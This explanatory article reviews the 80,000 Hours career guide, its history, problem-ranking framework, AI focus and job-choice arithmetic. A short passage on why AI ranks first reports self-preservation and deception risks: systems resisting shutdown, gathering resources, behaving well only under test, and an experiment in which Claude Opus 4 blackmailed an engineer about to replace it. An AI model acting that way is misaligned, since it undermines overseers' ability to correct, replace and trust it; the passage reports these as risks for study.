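# The 80,000 Hours career guide and its use for careers in AI safety

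## What is the 80,000 Hours career guide?

The 80,000 Hours career guide is a free, book-length guide to choosing satisfying work that is useful to others. Benjamin Todd wrote it, and 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit he co-founded, publishes it online. The current edition dates from May 2026 and is also sold as a Penguin Random House book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

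In 80,000 Hours' *Introduction* to the guide, Todd describes how the organisation began. While studying physics and philosophy at Oxford, he had a job lined up in investment management and was also considering an academic career. The careers advisers he spoke to knew more about how to get a job than about which jobs were worth having. At a lunchtime seminar, the ethicist Toby Ord presented studies showing that the cost of saving a life varies enormously between countries. Through Ord, Todd met William MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, and in 2011 the two gave a lecture on what these differences meant for choosing a career. Five of the roughly thirty people there changed their plans, and several asked for an organisation that would take the question further. Today 80,000 Hours has about 50 staff, is funded by donations, and produces research, a podcast, a job board and free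 one-on-one advice. It became independent of its parent charity, Effective Ventures, in 2025, as 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that May.

The organisation developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most. Ord and MacAskill were among the movement's founders. Its members compare ways of doing good by their results, and many give away a fixed share of their income or choose their work on this basis. They have focused most on global health, factory farming, pandemics and risks from AI.

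Todd's case for thinking hard about a career still relies heavily on Ord's comparison. British health authorities regard a medicine as good value if it costs no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life. The cheapest of 108 health measures that one large project assessed for developing countries cost about £10 to £20 for the same benefit. Todd reports that ordinary people guess the best charities are about 50% more effective than the average one, while experts in global health put the ratio at around 100 to 1. From this he infers that ten years at one of the best organisations in a field could achieve what would take 1,000 years at a typical one. This inference is hasty, because the figures compare treatments and charities, and they apply to jobs only if a worker's contribution rises in proportion to her employer's effectiveness. Todd also calculates, with much weaker assumptions,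 that it would be worth spending up to 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, on research that made a career just 1% better.

### The argument in order

The guide has fifteen chapters in four sections, which run from what to want out of a career to how to get the next job. Todd first argues that people come to enjoy work by getting good at something that helps others, so pursuing one of the two aims in the book's subtitle mostly helps with the other.

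The second section is about how to help. Its main idea is problem choice, which means deciding which of the world's problems to work on by comparing how large each is, how few people and resources already go to it, and how much extra effort would achieve. Todd thinks this decision can matter more than the choice of job within a field. In the guide, a pressing problem is one on which an additional person can expect to do unusually much good. 80,000 Hours' *Summary* of the guide puts risks from advanced AI at the top of the current list of these problems, which also includes engineered pandemics. Beyond the traditional helping professions, Todd's ways to contribute include research, government, building organisations, spreading ideas, and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income). One chapter, for people who will not or cannot change jobs, recommends donating, political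 advocacy and helping others who do effective work.

The guide next covers career capital, Todd's term for the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that put a person in a better position to have an impact later. It also covers personal fit, which is how well someone can expect to perform in a job compared with the typical person in that field. Since few people can judge their fit in advance, the guide includes exploration, which means trying out or investigating several paths to learn which is best. Todd suggests approaching this like a scientist with a hypothesis, by making a best guess, writing down what is most uncertain about it, and then looking for an easy way to find out.

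Exercises at the end of each part help readers turn all of this into a written career plan. Todd advises them to expect the plan to change and to review it every year or two. They should have some long-term vision but put most of their effort into the next step, and keep a plan B and a fallback "plan Z". Over a career, the emphasis moves from exploring to building career capital to what Todd calls deploying it on a pressing problem. The final chapters cover job hunting and networking, and recommend talking to people and doing samples of the work instead of sending CVs to advertised posts.

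### Why not "follow your passion"?

Todd contrasts this argument with the advice his generation grew up with, which was to follow your passion. He objects to that advice in the guide's first chapter, *We reviewed over 60 studies about what makes for a dream job*. He argues that many people have no passion that relates to a career, and that telling them to follow one only makes them feel inadequate. Passion is not enough either, because a basketball fan who works in the NBA will still dislike the job if their colleagues are bad and their pay is unfair. People's interests also change more than they expect, so those who start from their present interests rule out work they might have come to love.

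Todd's most striking evidence is a survey of 500 Canadian students. Almost 90% named something in music, art or sport as their greatest passion, while under 3% of Canadian jobs were in sport or the arts. Even if only one student in ten pursued such a passion, about three people would compete for each job. This is good evidence that the advice to follow your passion cannot work for most people who take it literally. It is little help in judging whether the few who succeed are happy, so Todd turns to research on job satisfaction. That research finds that how well a job matches a person's interests correlates only weakly with satisfaction. Freedom in how to do the work, clear tasks, variety and feedback correlate about twice as strongly.

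Todd draws five ingredients of a dream job from this literature: engaging work, work that helps others, work one is good at, supportive colleagues, and no serious drawbacks such as a long commute or unfair pay. The list doesn't include high income. In the American survey data he uses, doubling household income from $40,000 to $80,000 was associated with a rise in life satisfaction from about 6.5 to 7 out of 10. Todd notes that these are correlations and that a third factor, such as good health, might raise both income and happiness. He stresses this caution less for his five ingredients, but it applies to them too, since people who already like their jobs may well describe them as more varied and their colleagues as more helpful. The list also leaves out an easy life, and Todd instead recommends demands slightly above one's present ability, in a supportive setting.

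### From the 2016 guide to the 2026 book

The core of the argument dates from 2016, when the guide first went online. ClearerThinking's *80,000 Hours* (2016), a notice on a website about better reasoning, listed the guide's main lessons: do something you are good at that makes the world better, do not wait for a passion to reveal itself, and choose problems that are large, neglected and feasible to work on. Todd and his colleagues then self-published the text as a paperback. The copyright page of Todd's *80,000 Hours* (2016) dates the first printing to 2016, although the organisation has since also dated the book to 2017.

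In 2019 the organisation replaced the guide as its core content with a "key ideas" series, which was more serious in tone and focused more on impact. The staff expected people to spend less time on the site but hoped to appeal to those most likely to change careers. When 80,000 Hours brought the guide back in 2023, it explained that reading time had fallen further than expected. Its user survey also showed that people who had changed careers were more likely to have used the old guide, which had stayed on the site throughout. The guide had been around for longer, so it had more time to reach people who later changed careers, which weakens the comparison. The organisation still found the evidence persuasive enough to return to the older format, updated with its newer views.

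The 2023 edition had twelve parts. It reversed some earlier advice on career capital, described the organisation's focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) more openly, and put more stress on avoiding harm. Its passage on earning to give discussed Sam Bankman-Fried by name. He had been the most famous example of that path, but FTX, the crypto exchange he founded, collapsed in November 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. The 2026 summary words the advice on avoiding harm more strongly and makes it an exception to the guide's usual method of comparing expected results. Readers are to eliminate options that might cause significant harm or compromise their character, even if they believe those options would do a lot of good overall.

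Todd spent most of a year on the 2026 revision. *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2026) lists new chapters on the skills that will be most valuable as AI spreads, the most pressing AI risks and how to make career decisions. The revision also adds advice on career capital and job hunting in light of AI, and more material for people in mid-career. It gives five ingredients of a dream job, down from six on the front page of the 2023 edition, 80,000 Hours' *Find a fulfilling career that does good*.

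Even so, it remains a general career book, and none of its fifteen chapter titles mentions AI. Some people had suggested, half-jokingly, that the organisation rename itself "20,000 Hours", because the decisive years for AI might be so few. Bella and 80000_Hours answer that short timelines are possible but not certain, and that a career would be most people's biggest opportunity to do good even if the next five to ten years turned out to be the crucial ones. They add that a new book about careers in the age of AI might have been more popular, but it would have taken about four times as long to write, and they already knew that the guide worked.

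80,000 Hours calls the guide "cause-agnostic", meaning it does not assume in advance which problem to work on. This is true of its method but less true of its conclusions. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) describes a new chapter as explaining why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society", and since 2025 the organisation has concentrated its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Readers can use the advice on job satisfaction or finding a good fit without accepting these views about AI.

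### Readers and reception

Todd first wrote for recent graduates who were able to put impact first, and he now writes for career changers too. The organisation acknowledges that many people cannot make social impact a priority.

According to the March 2026 announcement by Bella and 80000_Hours, the self-published book reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new one would reach about 200,000 within two years. Larger numbers in circulation refer to the organisation as a whole. In the 2026 introduction, Todd writes that over 10 million people have read its advice and that more than 3,000 of them have, by their own accounts, changed their career path as a result.

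The guide's influence is easier to see within effective altruism. The announcement cites the EA Survey, a recurring survey of people in the movement, for the claim that 80,000 Hours is the biggest single entry point. In the 2024 round, 15.8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, more than through any other organisation but fewer than the 17.9% who had heard of it from someone they knew. Excluding respondents who came to the survey through 80,000 Hours, its share was 11.5%. These figures cover the organisation's podcast and other work as well as the guide, and they describe people who joined the movement, not the much larger number who only read some career advice.

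Sales of the new edition are harder to judge. In launch week, Todd reported in *This feels like my life's work, and it's out today* that the book was first in its Amazon category in both the United States and Britain. Penguin, the British publisher, calls *80,000 Hours* an "instant Sunday Times bestseller" on its page for the book. The American publisher's description of Todd's *80,000 Hours* (2026) calls it a "national bestseller" without naming a list. None of these claims includes the number of copies sold, so they don't show whether the book is on course for 200,000 readers.

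Reviews of the book have been favourable so far, but few are from outsiders. Most of the endorsements in 80,000 Hours' *We've Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch* are from sympathetic writers and people who credit the organisation with their own careers. Publishers Weekly's *80,000 Hours*, a trade magazine review, is independent and favourable. It calls the book "deeply researched" and finds that Todd challenges conventional wisdom convincingly, but it is one paragraph long and mostly summary. It also treats his $100,000 threshold, above which he thinks more money matters little, as an individual's pay, when it refers to household income in 2009. He puts the equivalent for someone living alone in the United States at about $75,000 in 2025. The economist Russ Roberts challenged Todd more in an interview for his podcast EconTalk, the Hoover Institution's *Making your 80,000 hours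 count* (2026). They debated whether Jeff Bezos has lived a worthy life and why most people will not give up a tenth of their income to save lives abroad.

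## How does the guide rank the world's problems, and why does AI come first?

The guide's three factors for comparing problems (scale, neglectedness and solvability) come from a formula for how much good one more person would do by joining the work on a problem. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours later gave it a quantitative form:

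Good done per extra person =
(good done per share of the problem solved)
× (share solved per proportional increase in resources)
× (proportional increase in resources per extra person)

Scale is how much good it does to solve a given share of a problem, or how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours measures it by asking how much of the problem would be solved if present effort doubled. Neglectedness is the percentage that one more person adds to those resources. A newcomer adds 1% to a field of 100 people, but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000.

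Problems differ so much on each factor that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, with two points for every factor of ten. It ranks problems by the sum of their three scores, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. In the published rubric, a problem that attracts $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that attracts $1 billion scores 4. If annual spending on a problem grows from $10 million to $1 billion, an extra person is therefore worth a hundredth as much as before, other things equal. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by four points or more, and treats smaller gaps as close calls. Readers can add up to four points for their personal fit.

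### AI risk's scores and the growth of the field

Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, set out the organisation's early case for working on AI risk. Wiblin gave it these scores:

| Factor | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
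| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% |

The scores total 27. A scale score of 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3%. Doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of that risk, and one person joining a field of 100 would provide a hundredth of that extra effort. By this arithmetic, each newcomer in 2017 had roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. 80,000 Hours warns against relying on such absolute figures and prefers to use the scores for comparisons.

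Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. The current edition of the guide cites a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says this is probably an underestimate, because it covers only groups that describe their work as AI safety, and suggests that a few thousand people now focus on the most important risks. The Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity, employs about as many. The guide's chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a rougher figure of $1 billion a year for spending on AI alignment and control (making AI systems act as intended, and limiting the damage if they don't). Todd describes this as an upper estimate.

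This growth has lowered AI risk's neglectedness score from 8 to as low as 4 if measured by money, or by about three points if measured by people. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas. A thousandfold lead is six points. Losing four would leave a two-point, or tenfold, lead, which is a close call by the organisation's own rule.

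80,000 Hours can keep AI far ahead only if it thinks the risk is now larger, or easier to reduce, than it seemed in 2016. It has reasons to think both, since AI has advanced faster than it expected and researchers now have many concrete projects to work on. But raising the estimated risk from 3% to 10% adds only one point, so most of the difference would have to come from solvability. A partial defence is that money and people are not interchangeable. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that the field had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. Wherever that is still true, the value of an extra researcher has fallen less than the spending figures imply.

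### From global health to AI

Todd presents the ranking as the result of a search that began in 2009 with global poverty. The world's 800 million poorest people live on about $1,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of what someone on the American poverty line lives on, so he expects resources to go about 20 times as far in helping them. He cautiously estimates that choosing the best health programmes multiplies the impact by another five, which makes working on them about 100 times as effective as typical work on social problems in a rich country.

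Todd then looked for problems that were even larger or more neglected. Factory farming affects around a trillion animals a year by his estimate, and philanthropic work against it receives about $400 million in total. Future generations could far outnumber the people alive today, but they cannot vote or buy anything. To show how much counting them matters, Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse for someone who counts only the present generation, but incomparably worse for someone who also counts the people who would have lived later.

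This reasoning led 80,000 Hours to focus on existential risks other than climate change, the one that most people would name. Todd expects climate change to do enormous damage, especially to the poor, but finds nothing in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to suggest that it will end civilisation. Efforts to address it also receive about $1.6 trillion a year in finance of all kinds. Spending aimed at the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion, although an engineered disease could kill most of the world's population. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, six years before COVID-19.

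AI moved to the top of the ranking in 2016, the year a Google DeepMind system beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, much sooner than experts had predicted. Todd's argument starts from the possibility of AI taking over AI research. Each generation of systems would then help build the next, and decades of technological change might happen in a few years. 80,000 Hours sees two main dangers in this, and the first is that people lose control. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, because they cannot write goals into them directly. A system trained to pursue long-term goals has reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, whatever those goals are, and a capable one might behave well only while it is being tested. Todd cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 used compromising emails to blackmail an engineer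 who was about to replace it, though he notes that researchers still disagree about why it did so.

The other danger is that a dictator could run an army and administration with obedient AI, without the loyalty of soldiers and officials that dictators have always needed. This could happen even if developers solved the problem of controlling AI. Todd thinks only tens of people work directly on preventing it.

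The 2026 edition therefore ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the three most pressing problems, and describes them as nearly tied. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change follow. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and removed "meta" problems, which included research into priorities.

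Todd estimates that work on AI risk is "plausibly another 100 times" as effective as the best work in global health. He starts from the claim that AI risk receives less than 1% as much investment as global health. If the two problems were equally large and returns diminished logarithmically, this difference alone would make an extra worker about 100 times as useful. He then adjusts the estimate up because the stakes are higher and down because AI risk is harder to reduce, which brings it back to 100. Combined with the earlier hundredfold step, this makes AI work 10,000 times as effective as a typical job on American social problems. In 2017, when its scores implied differences of that size, 80,000 Hours wrote that it did not believe them, because very high scores often reflect mistakes and work on less pressing problems can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. The same caution applies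 to Todd's 10,000 figure.

### Weaknesses of the method

The scores depend on how each problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the right definition. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and advises readers to define each problem clearly and use the same definition for every factor. The choice of definition also affects its own conclusions. In its May strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the risks from advanced AI as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin", while the guide places engineered pandemics almost level with them. The two views are compatible mainly because the strategy counts pandemics that AI makes easier to cause as an AI problem.

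Solvability is even harder to estimate. Until early 2017 it was a qualitative score. 80000_Hours (2017), in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve. The new definition is precise, but nobody has the data to apply it to AI risk. Wiblin's figure of 1% was a judgement, and if the true figure were 0.1%, the total score would drop by two points.

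In 2019, John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, made a more basic criticism. He argued that what ultimately matters is how much good an additional unit of resources does, and that people should estimate this directly where they can instead of scoring three factors. The formula supports his argument, because existing resources appear in both solvability and neglectedness and cancel out when the two are multiplied. This leaves the share of the problem that one more person would solve, and anyone who already knew that share would not need a neglectedness score. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a doctoral thesis chapter, was posted in response to Halstead. Critics in the same debate have also pointed out that people work on particular projects, not on a problem in general. Projects can differ in value as much as whole problems do.

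80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are better where good data exist, as they often do in health. It defends using the three factors for original research, political advocacy and fields without tested methods. In these areas a direct estimate would be little more than a guess, and separate factors at least show which assumption most affects the result. This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a way to organise a discussion, but it also means that the scores for AI risk, the top-ranked problem, are among the hardest to check.

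Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only if extra effort brings diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most fields because people take the best opportunities first, and it assumes that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem. It accepts that returns could increase at very small scales, where a lone researcher has no colleagues to learn from and no institutions to build on, but it doubts that this is common across whole fields. AI safety has a few thousand people, so it has probably outgrown that stage. People may also neglect a problem for good reasons. For example, ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the task is too hard.

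The scale score for AI depends on values as well as facts. The rubric treats a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction as equivalent to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls this equivalence extremely uncertain, and someone who gives less weight to future people would reject it. Todd replies that the case for working on AI holds even if only people alive today count. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save 80 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation. He finds it plausible that 10,000 dedicated people could achieve this, which comes to 8,000 lives each, perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by earning to give for global health. This advantage is smaller than it would be if future generations counted, and Todd has no direct evidence for his estimate of what 10,000 people could do.

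Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described by 80,000 Hours, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The organisation expects both groups would give higher figures now, given the progress since then. It also argues that a 10% chance of a rapid transformation would justify preparing for one, though it concedes that the uncertainty makes AI harder to weigh against problems such as factory farming. This roughly eightfold difference between the forecasts changes the score by less than two points on the logarithmic scale. Doubts about solvability and the value of future lives could easily change the total by more, so they give more reason to question AI's top ranking.

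### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI

For nine years 80,000 Hours ranked AI first while still researching and promoting careers in many other areas. 80,000 Hours (2025) then announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It argued that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, and that the organisation was well placed to bring people into the field while there was still time to influence those laws and norms.

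The announcement said that 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and that readers could assume it would publish no new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future. It would also do less to build the effective altruism movement. Its job board would still list other kinds of work but hold them to a higher standard, and it would keep its older articles online but promote them less. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons would still fit the focus on AI if it helped the transition to AGI go well. 80,000 Hours went ahead with the book because it was nearly finished, had a publisher and would reach new readers.

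The organisation has since become less definite about dates. Through January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" in the version on the organisation's website. It now refers to AGI "within the next decade". According to a note, the organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Small Wars Journal (2026), a site about military affairs, reproduced the list of problems that January with the older phrase "as soon as 2030". In May 2026, 80,000 Hours still described AI as its focus, on the grounds that only a few thousand people work on the problem and that they can still influence how governments and companies handle it.

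The most detailed objection came from a commenter on the announcement, who welcomed more work on AI but thought 80,000 Hours should have launched it under a separate name. The commenter argued that over thirteen years the organisation had built an audience, a place in search results and a reputation for helping people who did not share its view of AI, and that newer groups could not replace these quickly. The commenter added that if AGI were five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be as effective as possible, whether or not they accepted the forecast.

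80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that its main decision was how to use the staff and audience it already had. It thought the existing site did not convey how urgent the problem was. It agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important, and said the career guide would stay central and still teach readers to compare problems for themselves. It also admitted that it might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI. Readers with other priorities do lose out, because they are left with advice that 80,000 Hours has mostly stopped updating, or with smaller organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. The decision is also in tension with an earlier post about coordination, in which 80,000 Hours argued that the more people a community has, the more reason they have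 to spread out over different issues.

Others complained about the process. A student who used 80,000 Hours' material to introduce newcomers at a university group objected that the organisation had neither consulted the movement nor warned it. Some members answered that the decision only made official an emphasis that had existed for years, and that announcing it was more honest. 80,000 Hours said it had published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and adjust their own plans. Publishing it helps groups that want to fill the gaps, but doesn't replace consulting them before the decision.

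80,000 Hours also did not say what would make it reverse course. It set "a reasonably high threshold" for changing the strategy and planned to identify signs that it was going wrong. In May 2026 it stated that it would change its work if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but did not specify what evidence would change its mind. Staff have accepted that their reputation would suffer if AI progress stalled. One said that a stall would probably be better for the world, and that she would still be glad to have stated an uncertain view openly when she held it.

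## How should a person compare jobs, and what changes if AI advances quickly?

Once a person has chosen a problem, the 2026 guide uses five factors to compare jobs: career capital, personal fit, immediate impact, supportive conditions and exploration value. Immediate impact depends on how pressing the problem is and how much the job contributes to solving it. Supportive conditions include engaging work, helpful colleagues, basic needs and room for other personal goals. Exploration value, which Todd discusses in 80,000 Hours' *When should you settle in your career?*, is the value of the information a job gives about which path is best.

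The guide is inconsistent about how these factors combine. In 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, Todd first gives a formula that adds fit to career capital, immediate impact and supportive conditions. He then points out that fit also affects the other factors, and that a person's expected impact is the job's average impact multiplied by their fit.

Adding impact and personal fit can rank jobs differently from multiplying them. Suppose one job has an average impact of 10 and another has 4, and a person would perform at 0.3 times the average in the first and 1.5 times in the second. Adding gives 10.3 for the first job and 5.5 for the second, while multiplying gives 3 and 6. Only multiplying supports Todd's advice that people should never take a high-impact job they would be bad at. 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scores for problems avoid this difficulty, but rating jobs from one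 to ten and totalling the columns does not.

### Career capital

80,000 Hours' *Career capital* lists five components of career capital. Skills and knowledge matter most, and people build them fastest in demanding jobs with plenty of feedback. Connections include mentors, friends and future collaborators. Credentials are anything that proves ability to an employer, from a law degree to a programmer's published code. Character covers traits such as honesty and good judgement, which colleagues and incentives can strengthen or erode. Runway is how long a person could live comfortably with no income. In the previous edition, *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* recommended at least six months of runway, and 12 to 18 months for the freedom to make a major career change.

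Todd argues that people should invest in career capital because most do their best work in middle age. Average earnings in the United States peak at around 50, at more than double their level at 25. Founders aged 50 are about twice as likely to succeed as founders aged 30. These figures show that people can improve a great deal, but not which jobs or courses cause the improvement.

Whether to delay having an impact in order to train depends on a person's time horizon, the number of years over which they expect to be able to use what they learn. In 80,000 Hours' example, one year of training makes someone 30% more productive. Over five years, four years at 1.3 give 5.2 units of output, against 5 for starting work at once. Over three years, training gives 2.6 against 3. The general rule is that training pays when

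time horizon > years of training × (1 + gain) ÷ gain

With one year of training and a 30% gain, the break-even horizon is about 4.3 years. Todd also cites college graduates' roughly 50% higher earnings as a sign that study can be worth a delay. By the same formula, a four-year degree with a 50% gain needs a horizon of 12 years. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the guide cites, estimates that the final year alone raises earnings by about 30%, which makes it a much better investment than the earlier years. A student in the final year should therefore finish even on a five-year horizon, while someone about to enrol would need a longer one. Earnings are an imperfect guide here, since graduates may earn more partly because they hold a degree and not because of any skill they learned.

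The calculation also assumes that every year offers the same opportunities. Todd expects the most important moments for AI to come when companies deploy very advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, so he advises people to be in the best position before then. If the last of three years counted double, training would almost break even, giving 3.9 against 4 without it. For people who spread ideas or build movements, early work counts for more because it compounds.

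80,000 Hours has changed its advice on which career capital to build. The early guide recommended broad, flexible skills, because people have most of their impact in their forties and the best opportunities might have changed by then. In its 2017 annual report, the organisation instead favoured narrow capital that people could apply directly to the problems that seemed most important at the time. It left the older advice on its website without a warning until a reader pointed out the contradiction, and then apologised. The 2023-era edition recommended transferable capital early in a career, other things equal, but warned that the most impactful jobs often require specialist knowledge.

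The 2026 edition puts less weight on this distinction. Todd tells readers to ask people a few steps ahead of them how to advance fastest, and he warns against taking prestigious jobs or degrees by default. Spending two years at a consulting firm before joining a nonprofit makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior role at the nonprofit.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2019 that 80,000 Hours' emphasis on skill gaps undervalued networks and credentials. The five components include both, but the guide treats skills as the foundation, on the grounds that people make connections more easily when they have something useful to offer. Todd's experience supports Ngo's point about networks, since he says that meeting Toby Ord as an undergraduate shaped his whole career.

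### Personal fit

Todd thinks people underestimate the importance of fit because they underestimate how much performance varies. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields, which found that the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. Differences are smaller in ordinary jobs, but Todd finds that the best workers in almost any field produce significantly more than typical workers.

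Large differences in output matter for choosing a job only if a person can predict whether their own output will be high or low. Todd's evidence on this comes from a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies, spanning a century, of the tests employers use to select staff. The table gives some of the correlations he reports. The last column converts each into the chance that the better-scoring of two candidates will also perform better, assuming that scores and performance are normally distributed.

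| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Match with interests | 0.24 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Even the best method predicts job performance only moderately better than a coin toss. A candidate who does better than 84% of others in a structured interview can expect to perform at about the 66th percentile. These tests therefore can't predict most of the gap between star performers and the rest. Some of the gap comes from luck, as Todd acknowledges, and some from the workplace. He cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm. Fit is still worth pursuing, but anyone's gain from choosing well is much smaller than the hundredfold differences between the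 most and least productive people.

The correlation of 0.07 between years of experience and job performance also fits poorly with the argument for career capital. If people become several times more productive over a career, the correlation should be higher. One possible explanation is that employers compare applicants for the same job, while much of the benefit of career capital comes from moving into better jobs. Years of experience may also be a poor measure of what someone has learned.

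Todd concludes that people should check their best guesses in the outside world instead of consulting their feelings, using a ladder of increasingly expensive tests:

1. Read about the job and ask AI models what it is like (2–5 hours).
2. Talk to someone in the field, and to a friend for an outside view (about two hours each).
3. Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two (20 hours).
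4. Do a relevant project, volunteer or apply for jobs (1–4 weeks).
5. Only then commit to an internship, placement or degree (2–24 months).

He suggests stopping when the best guess no longer changes or the time set aside runs out. The meta-analysis only modestly supports the idea that sampling the work is much more accurate than an interest-based career test, since the two are just three percentage points apart in the table. It also measures employers' judgements of applicants, not people's judgements of themselves. The better argument for the ladder is that it takes little time. Someone can learn from twenty hours of conversations that a job is mostly grant applications, and learning this before starting a doctorate saves years.

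### Exploration

People often have to try a job to find out whether it suits them, because predictions of fit are so unreliable. 80,000 Hours adapts several rules from research on how to balance exploring new options against using the best one found so far.

Todd illustrates the first with a slot machine that has two arms. One always pays $2, and the other is equally likely to pay $0 every time or $3 every time. Someone with a single pull should take the certain $2, because the other arm is worth only $1.50 on average. With two pulls, starting with either arm is worth the same on average. Someone with three or more should try the uncertain arm first, since they can keep pulling it if it pays $3 and switch if it pays nothing. Todd calls this the upper-confidence rule. Applied to careers, it means ranking options by how good they would be if things went well, trying the top one, and moving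 down the list if it fails. He suggests judging options by their top 5% of scenarios when young, and widening that to the top 10% or 20% with age.

The upper-confidence rule assumes that people can find out fairly quickly whether an option works, can return to the safe one, and have a realistic idea of the upside. Todd notes that more than 75% of top-division college basketball players expected to turn professional, but only 2% did. He then argues that people underestimate themselves at difficult tasks such as founding an organisation, so many should aim higher. The research he cites for this is about how people rank themselves against others. It also finds that people are overconfident about probabilities, and the rule depends on probabilities.

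Todd's career example compares a safe corporate job, in which a person earns to give, with an attempt to enter AI policy. Policy would have twice the impact but offers only a 25% chance of success. With one irreversible choice, the safe job is better, at 1 unit a year against an expected 0.5. If a person can switch back, the answer depends on how long a failed attempt takes. Suppose it takes two years and achieves nothing. Over a horizon of *T* years, trying policy first yields

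0.25 × 2*T* + 0.75 × (*T* − 2) = 1.25*T* − 1.5

This exceeds *T*, the yield of the safe job, only when the horizon is longer than six years. Over 40 years, trying policy first yields 48.5 and the safe job yields 40, but over five years the yields are 4.75 and 5. The threshold falls to three years if failure becomes clear within one year, and rises to 18 if the chance of success is only 10%. Finding out quickly whether a job is working can therefore matter as much as how well it could go.

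In another example, Todd supposes that a person has a 50% chance of finding a career four times better than their present one, and concludes that on a ten-year horizon they could spend up to five years searching. This assumes they would have no impact if the search failed. If they could return to their old career, their average impact after the search would be 2.5 times what it is now, and the limit would be six years. Both figures are maximums rather than targets, because a search that long would do no better on average than staying put.

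For people who know very little about their options, Todd discusses the 37% rule, which comes from a puzzle about an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by rejecting the first 37% and then taking the next one who beats all of them. In a 40-year career, this would mean trying jobs for nearly 15 years. But the puzzle assumes that nobody can return to a rejected option, which makes exploring riskier than it usually is in a career. It also assumes that people know nothing about an option before trying it, which makes exploring more useful than it is. And it treats hiring the second-best candidate as a complete failure, although few people need the single best job. Todd keeps only the general idea of setting aside time to try several paths. He recommends starting with those that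 are easy to leave and including one "wildcard" outside one's normal experience.

Todd's last rule is to quit if in doubt. He bases it on an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, who recruited people who were deeply unsure about a major change, such as leaving a job or a relationship. Of those who remained undecided after some advice, 22,500 tossed a coin. Levitt asked them two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were. Todd reports that those who made an important change gained 2.2 points of happiness out of 10.

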